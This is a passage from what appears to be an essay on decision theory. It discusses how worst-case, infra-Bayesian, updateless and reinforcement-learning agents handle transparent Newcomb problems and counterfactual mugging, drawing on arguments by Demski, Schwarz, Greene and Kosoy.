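With a finite Nirvana, the requirement that the agent never exposes the mistake is too strict. In the mugging with a biased coin, the agent had a 1% chance of proving the predictor wrong, and it still greatly undervalued paying. A test that happens too rarely for the size of the reward has nearly the same effect as a test that never happens. This is a reason to prefer the testing explanation when we want to know how badly an agent will misjudge a policy, since the chance of exposing a wrong prediction comes in degrees and impossibility doesn't.

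### Does this show that counterfactuals are unsolved?

One critic of the Nirvana trick argues that the failure in the full-box version is not an edge case, and that it shows the trick does not solve the problem of counterfactuals at all. In the critic's view, the trick returns only what its designer put in. The agent one-boxes or two-boxes where it would see proof that it takes that action, and learns nothing about the cases in between.

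The mugging with a coin that never lands heads supports part of this. The designer adds the rule that acts must match predictions, and the rule has no consequences where the agent never acts. It does not specify what Omega would have done if the agent's policy had been different.

But the rule does support some reasoning about situations that never arise, which is more than the critic allows. In the empty-box version, an agent with π_12 never sees an empty box, but it correctly works out that it benefits from its plan for seeing one. The rule fails only for plans that make a good situation possible, like the plan the full-box version requires.

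The critic's complaint is stronger against the separate lists of outcomes for each policy. Those lists give the right answer against a perfect Omega, but only because somebody has already written down what each policy leads to. An agent with such a list can choose the best policy without a theory of counterfactuals. The failure of the Nirvana trick shows that this information has to come from somewhere other than the agent's acts.

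Abram Demski is more optimistic about counterfactuals in general. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski calls the problem "mostly settled", provided that some of the mathematics works out. Demski starts with a minimal theory that has one basic axiom: if an agent believes that A would be true if B were, and B is true, then A must be true. The agent can therefore find out that such a belief is wrong only if B happens. When B is one of the agent's own acts, the agent can test the belief by performing the act.

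In the transparent problem, B stands for "box B is full", which is not an act and which Omega controls. An agent in e_22 can't make the box full to show what it would do. Demski's axiom thus gives a general reason why the test never takes place. The reason applies to any agent that checks its counterfactual beliefs against events, pessimist or not.

The minimal theory leaves beliefs about untested cases almost entirely up to the agent, much as the axioms of probability leave its starting probabilities open. Demski thinks this is too permissive, partly because it allows two-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb problem. He proposes that the value an agent expects from an act when considering it counterfactually should equal the value it expects conditional on performing that act. Demski argues that if the two differ, someone could offer the agent a series of bets that it would accept and be certain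 to lose money on overall.

This restriction gives no guidance when the condition has probability zero, the same difficulty that evidential theory had with a perfect Omega. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) avoids it by considering only reasoners that give every option some positive probability. The justification is that the decision-making system might change slightly in the seconds before it runs, so nobody can be completely sure what it will do.

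That kind of doubt would let an evidential agent include a full box in its calculations, since an agent that might one-box on a full box might also find one. It would not help the worst-case agent, because Murphy can still choose e_22, where box B is empty however unsure the agent is about its own policy. The agent needs a real chance of finding a full box in that environment, and uncertainty about itself does not create one.

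Demski's optimism doesn't extend to this problem either. Demski had not yet worked out a detailed theory, and wrote that none of the proposals deals with problems like counterfactual mugging, where an agent does best by following a plan that it would reject after updating on what it sees. Taking only box B while looking at $100 is such a plan. So the full-box failure isn't evidence against Demski's account of counterfactuals, but the account doesn't fix that failure.

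## Should a rational agent be expected to succeed here?

Decision theorists who accept the same payoff table disagree about whether earning $1 instead of $100 counts against an agent. Greene and defenders of functional decision theory think it does. Schwarz thinks the earnings prove little, because taking both boxes is rational once the agent can see the money. Kosoy cares about earnings but doubts that an agent that has to learn about its world could succeed in the full-box version. Her argument works better for some similar problems than for this one, and it hardly applies to an agent that already knows the rules for certain.

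### Judging agents by what they earn

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional decision theory does at least as well as causal and evidential decision theory in every fair problem. In the passage that Schwarz quotes, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in that problem. The full-box version seems fair by this definition, since Omega considers only what the agent would do with a full box.

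A restriction like this is necessary because anyone can design a problem that favors a particular habit. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that chooses whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Suppose a predictor pays $100 to agents that choose for this reason and nothing to anyone else. The alphabetical agents end up richest, but that doesn't make it irrational to choose differently.

Greene's theory-extensionality condition excludes cases in which the rule for rewarding agents refers to the decision theory they use. If a demon kills everyone who follows causal decision theory, their deaths are no evidence against the theory, just as a flu treatment is not worse than a placebo because someone poisoned all the patients who received it. The full-box version meets the condition, because Omega fills the box for any agent that would leave box A behind, whatever its reasons. For the same reason,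 Greene rejects the complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards a predicted act, and anyone who thinks that act is irrational should accept that rational agents end up poorer.

Greene finds it hard to accept that one agent could do worse than another because it is more rational, when the two have the same abilities, beliefs and luck.

Greene also requires the agents to have accurate beliefs, so this test doesn't straightforwardly count against the maximin rule. The worst-case agent's hard-coded environments include impossible cases. If it is given a separate list of outcomes for each policy, it earns $100 while still using maximin. By Greene's standard, then, the agent fails because of how it represents its beliefs, not because of its pessimism.

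Schwarz objects that the word "depends" in Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of fairness hides the disagreement. If it means evidential dependence, evidential decision theory will often earn more than functional decision theory. If it means causal dependence, a causal decision theorist can reply that even the ordinary Newcomb problem is unfair, because the payoff depends on what is already in box B, which the agent can't control. Schwarz sees no neutral definition of fairness under which functional decision theory always wins.

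### Once the money is in view

Schwarz's own argument starts at the moment of choice, when taking both boxes pays a dollar more and nothing the agent does can empty box B. How the agent got into this situation does not affect which act is better. Agents that take both boxes do better than agents that take one when they face the same boxes, and Schwarz thinks this comparison is fairer than comparing average wealth across a population.

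On this view, the second half of π_22 is not a mistake. But Schwarz would still object to the worst-case agent, because it is indifferent between the two acts even when it sees the money.

One of Schwarz's readers objected that if the predictor can't be wrong, a causal agent can never see a full box, so it makes no sense to say that the agent would do better there. Schwarz replied that he had meant the predictor in all his cases to be very reliable but fallible. His argument therefore doesn't directly address a perfect Omega, against which an agent with π_22 never gets to take the $101.

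Schwarz grants that an engineer who wanted to build an agent with high lifetime earnings would have to consider how others respond to its dispositions. But he denies that the engineer would always choose functional decision theory, and gives a case in which it does badly. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory ruled out having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. The theory therefore requires him to have children, and he leads a worse life than a causal agent would.

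Functional decision theory and Greene's position also differ on this case. Greene tests a decision theory by what adopting it causes, and excludes predictions made before the agent was born. The son's choice of theory can't affect his father's decision, so Greene's test would not support having children.

An agent can also prepare before Omega makes its prediction. In a later post, *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that many of his one-boxing students were convinced that their reasoning also applied when both boxes were transparent. They argued that committing to one box makes it likely that the money will be there. Schwarz agrees that anyone who can make a binding commitment before the prediction should do so. But an agent who is bound only carries out the plan and no longer decides anything. It can therefore be rational to bind yourself to take one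 box, and also rational to take both if you haven't bound yourself.

Abram Demski argues that we shouldn't settle the dispute by saying the two sides are answering different questions. *coherent care* contrasts two ways of understanding a decision problem. One treats it as a request for advice from someone who already has certain beliefs and options. The other treats it as a test that we can run different decision procedures through to see what each one earns. Demski prefers the second because it shows when a procedure doesn't fit a problem, for example when the beliefs we give the agent don't match what happens to agents that use that procedure. He calls a problem calibrated when they do match, and thinks it's unfair to blame an agent for a bad choice if we described its situation wrongly.

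One-boxing is better if we accept a suitable form of calibration and compare average earnings. But Demski admits that an updateless agent has to remember the beliefs it started with, while causal and evidential agents need only their present ones.

He also argues that an agent's decisions should serve a shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't set one decision against another. Advising an agent to two-box when the box is full does this, because an agent that plans to do so never sees the $100.

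### Kosoy's argument from learning

Kosoy holds decision theories to a different standard, which is whether an agent that starts out ignorant could learn to do well. She argues that we may not be able to expect this in problems that are not pseudocausal:

1. In such a problem, what the agent earns can depend on what it would do in a situation that its hypothesis says will never arise.
2. To do well, the agent must therefore be disposed to follow that hypothesis's best policy even if the situation does arise.
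3. But a learning agent has other hypotheses as well. If it sees something that one of them rules out, it has to drop that hypothesis and act on those that remain.
4. No learning agent can do both, so failing in such a problem doesn't show that an agent is irrational.

She concludes that the standard for a fair test should include pseudocausality. In her view, nobody should blame a learner for failing a test that rewards continuing to act on a refuted hypothesis, just as nobody blames an agent for failing a test that rewards choosing alphabetically.

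An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not choose to replace its own way of making decisions. Kosoy thinks this property is important enough to justify giving up part of Bayesian updating, but she is willing to give up reflective consistency in problems that are not pseudocausal.

We can measure that sacrifice in dollars. Suppose that before Omega makes its prediction, the worst-case agent can buy a device that forces it to follow π_21, and Omega fills the box for anyone who has the device. The agent values playing without the device at $1 and playing with it at $100. It would therefore pay up to $99 for the device, even though it could have followed π_21 for free.

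The critic of the Nirvana trick answered that learners should be held to a higher standard and learn to solve such problems despite the difficulty. Kosoy replied that an impossibility theorem probably rules this out, but she didn't state or prove one. She soon withdrew part of her claim, conceding that pseudocausality is not the right standard for physicalist agents.

Kosoy has not withdrawn the argument for other agents. In a formal treatment presented in 2025, she again argues that real agents are never certain which problem they face, so an event with probability zero should convince them that they face a different one. She proves results there about when worst-case agents succeed, but does not prove that learners must fail elsewhere.

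### Does the argument cover the full-box version?

The full-box version is an awkward example for Kosoy, because an agent that follows the best policy never sees anything the correct hypothesis rules out. With π_21, the agent expects a full box and finds one. A full box would be impossible only if the agent were going to take both boxes.

An agent can even learn to do well here without ever acting on a refuted hypothesis (the examples in this part are our own). Suppose it plays many rounds and considers two possibilities, that Omega is perfect and makes a new prediction each round, or that somebody always fills box B. The agent follows π_22 in the first round as a test. If the box is full, it knows that somebody always fills it, and it takes both boxes from then on. If the box is empty, it knows that Omega is predicting its choices, and it switches to π_21. The test costs it $99 at most.

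The infra-Bayesian agent can run the same test, but it can't use this method because it has no hypothesis that links the contents of the box to its policy.

Kosoy's argument does apply to the mugging with a coin that always lands tails. The payoff there depends on what the agent would do if the coin landed heads, which would refute the agent's hypothesis. An agent that would drop the hypothesis immediately if it saw heads would then refuse to pay, so the predictor gives it nothing.

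But the agent may be able to learn without dropping a refuted hypothesis immediately. Suppose it follows its plan to the end of each round and changes its beliefs only between rounds. If its hypothesis is right, it never sees heads and collects $10,000 every round. If its hypothesis is wrong, it pays $100 on the first heads and never pays again, so the loss is negligible over many rounds.

For this method to work, the agent must know when a round ends, and a single mistake must not do lasting harm. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* explains why the second condition matters, using two environments. In the first, a certain first move leads to the best possible outcome forever, and any other move leads to the worst. In the second, the effects are reversed. No policy does well in both, because the agent can't find out which environment it is in until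 it is too late. An impossibility theorem might hold for problems with such traps, where following a refuted hypothesis even once could be disastrous. It can't hold for every learner in every non-pseudocausal problem, because the learner in the full-box example succeeds.

Kosoy knows that an agent can learn by trying out whole policies and keeping the one with the highest payoff. She considers this irrelevant because she thinks a learner should exploit regularities in the world instead of testing policies blindly. That is reasonable, since the number of policies grows very quickly. But it changes her claim from "no agent can learn this" to "no agent can learn this efficiently", which is also unproved.

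### Problems that happen only once

Newcomb's problem is usually a single choice with known rules. An agent that is certain of those rules has only one hypothesis, so it has no other to adopt if that one is refuted. The requirement to drop refuted hypotheses therefore gives no reason to excuse the agent's failure.

Kosoy would question where that certainty came from. In a 2019 exchange with Demski in the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard*, she argued that we can't separate how an agent should decide from how it learned its beliefs. Realistic agents have to learn everything they know, and a model of the world means little without a method for learning models of that kind.

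Demski agreed that the two questions belong together, but disagreed that the agent must have met the predictor before. It could work through smaller problems of the same kind in its head and learn from those which strategies work. He was also concerned about the last such problem an agent expects to face, where it can't benefit in later rounds from being predictable.

Kosoy was not convinced that every such problem is fair. She once joked, half seriously, about a "predictor" consisting of one line of code that always defects, with a comment saying that it defects only because it knows you will. If describing a program as a predictor is enough to make it one, an agent can fail against a program that never responded to the agent.

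The full-box version is different because Omega's action depends on the agent's policy. If the agent has a separate list of outcomes for each policy, it can choose well without being completely certain of the rules.

There is also reason to be cautious about using learnability to decide which problems are fair, because a problem that looks unlearnable under one theory can be learnable under a later one. In the 2019 exchange, Kosoy said that the learning agents she then had in mind could not handle counterfactual mugging, and doubted that every sophisticated agent should be able to. She suggested letting the agent make commitments, so that it could observe how the predictor responds to them. Demski worried that an ignorant agent would make foolish commitments, and Kosoy replied that commitments would have to expire. Infra-Bayesian agents now solve counterfactual mugging without commitments,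 and Kosoy counts the problem as fair.

### What reinforcement learners settle on

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when rewards depend on an agent's policy as well as its acts. It considers value-based learners, which estimate the reward from each act in each situation and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate.

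If such a learner's estimates become accurate and its policy settles down, the policy must provably be ratifiable in every situation the learner keeps encountering. A policy is ratifiable if each act it chooses is the best available, given that the world is responding to that policy. The best policy overall may not be ratifiable.

In one version of the opaque Newcomb problem, a full box B holds $10 and box A holds $5. The predictor knows how likely the agent is to take only box B, and fills box B with that probability. Suppose the agent takes only box B 99% of the time. One-boxing then earns $9.90 on average and two-boxing earns $14.90, so the agent learns to take both boxes more often. Box B is then full less often, but two-boxing always earns $5 more on average. The only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time, which earns $5, although always taking only box B would earn $10.

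This seems to contradict Kosoy's claim in the 2019 exchange that any reinforcement learner will come to one-box if the ordinary problem repeats. The difference is in what Omega predicts. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions, Omega predicts the act itself and the agent can't randomize unpredictably. An agent that experiments with two-boxing then usually finds box B empty, so it learns that one-boxing earns more. In their own version, Omega knows only the probabilities of the agent's choices, so an agent that usually takes one box can experiment with taking both and find box B full.

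The same distinction matters in the full-box version (this application is our own). Suppose Omega knows only the probability that the learner would take one box on seeing box B full, and fills it with that probability. Each time the learner sees a full box, taking both pays $101 and taking one pays $100. If the learner keeps experimenting and its policy settles, it ends up with π_22 and earns $1.

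If Omega foresees each act, including the experiments, the learner can never take both boxes when box B is full, so it never finds out what that would pay. If it initially assumes that two-boxing on a full box pays $200, it keeps planning to take both and never discovers its mistake. If it initially assumes that this pays nothing, it finds out by experiment that one-boxing pays $100 and keeps one-boxing. As with the worst-case agent's tie, whether the learner gets the $100 depends on something unrelated to Omega, in this case its initial guess.

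Bell and colleagues describe what common algorithms do, without concluding that agents should take both boxes. They say the results are not always desirable and note that philosophers still dispute whether rational choices must be ratifiable. They also show that these algorithms fail in a version of the ordinary Newcomb problem, which makes it harder to excuse an agent just because familiar kinds of learners fail. Kosoy herself uses the failures of classical reinforcement learning as a reason to look for better agents.

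Some learners avoid this trap by assigning values to policies instead of acts. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners usually converge to the best policy they consider. They also suggest training an agent to predict what any given policy would earn, but did not test whether this is practical.

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to measure self-reflection, an ability that such problems demand. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, they studied environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would hypothetically do. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments, and propose using its performance as the measure.

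Aryal and colleagues took up the problem that Bell and colleagues had raised, and their worst-case agent one-boxed in the opaque version. But they built it for stateless problems, in which the agent sees nothing within a round that could guide its choice. It would have to be extended to handle the transparent version, in which the agent looks into box B before deciding.
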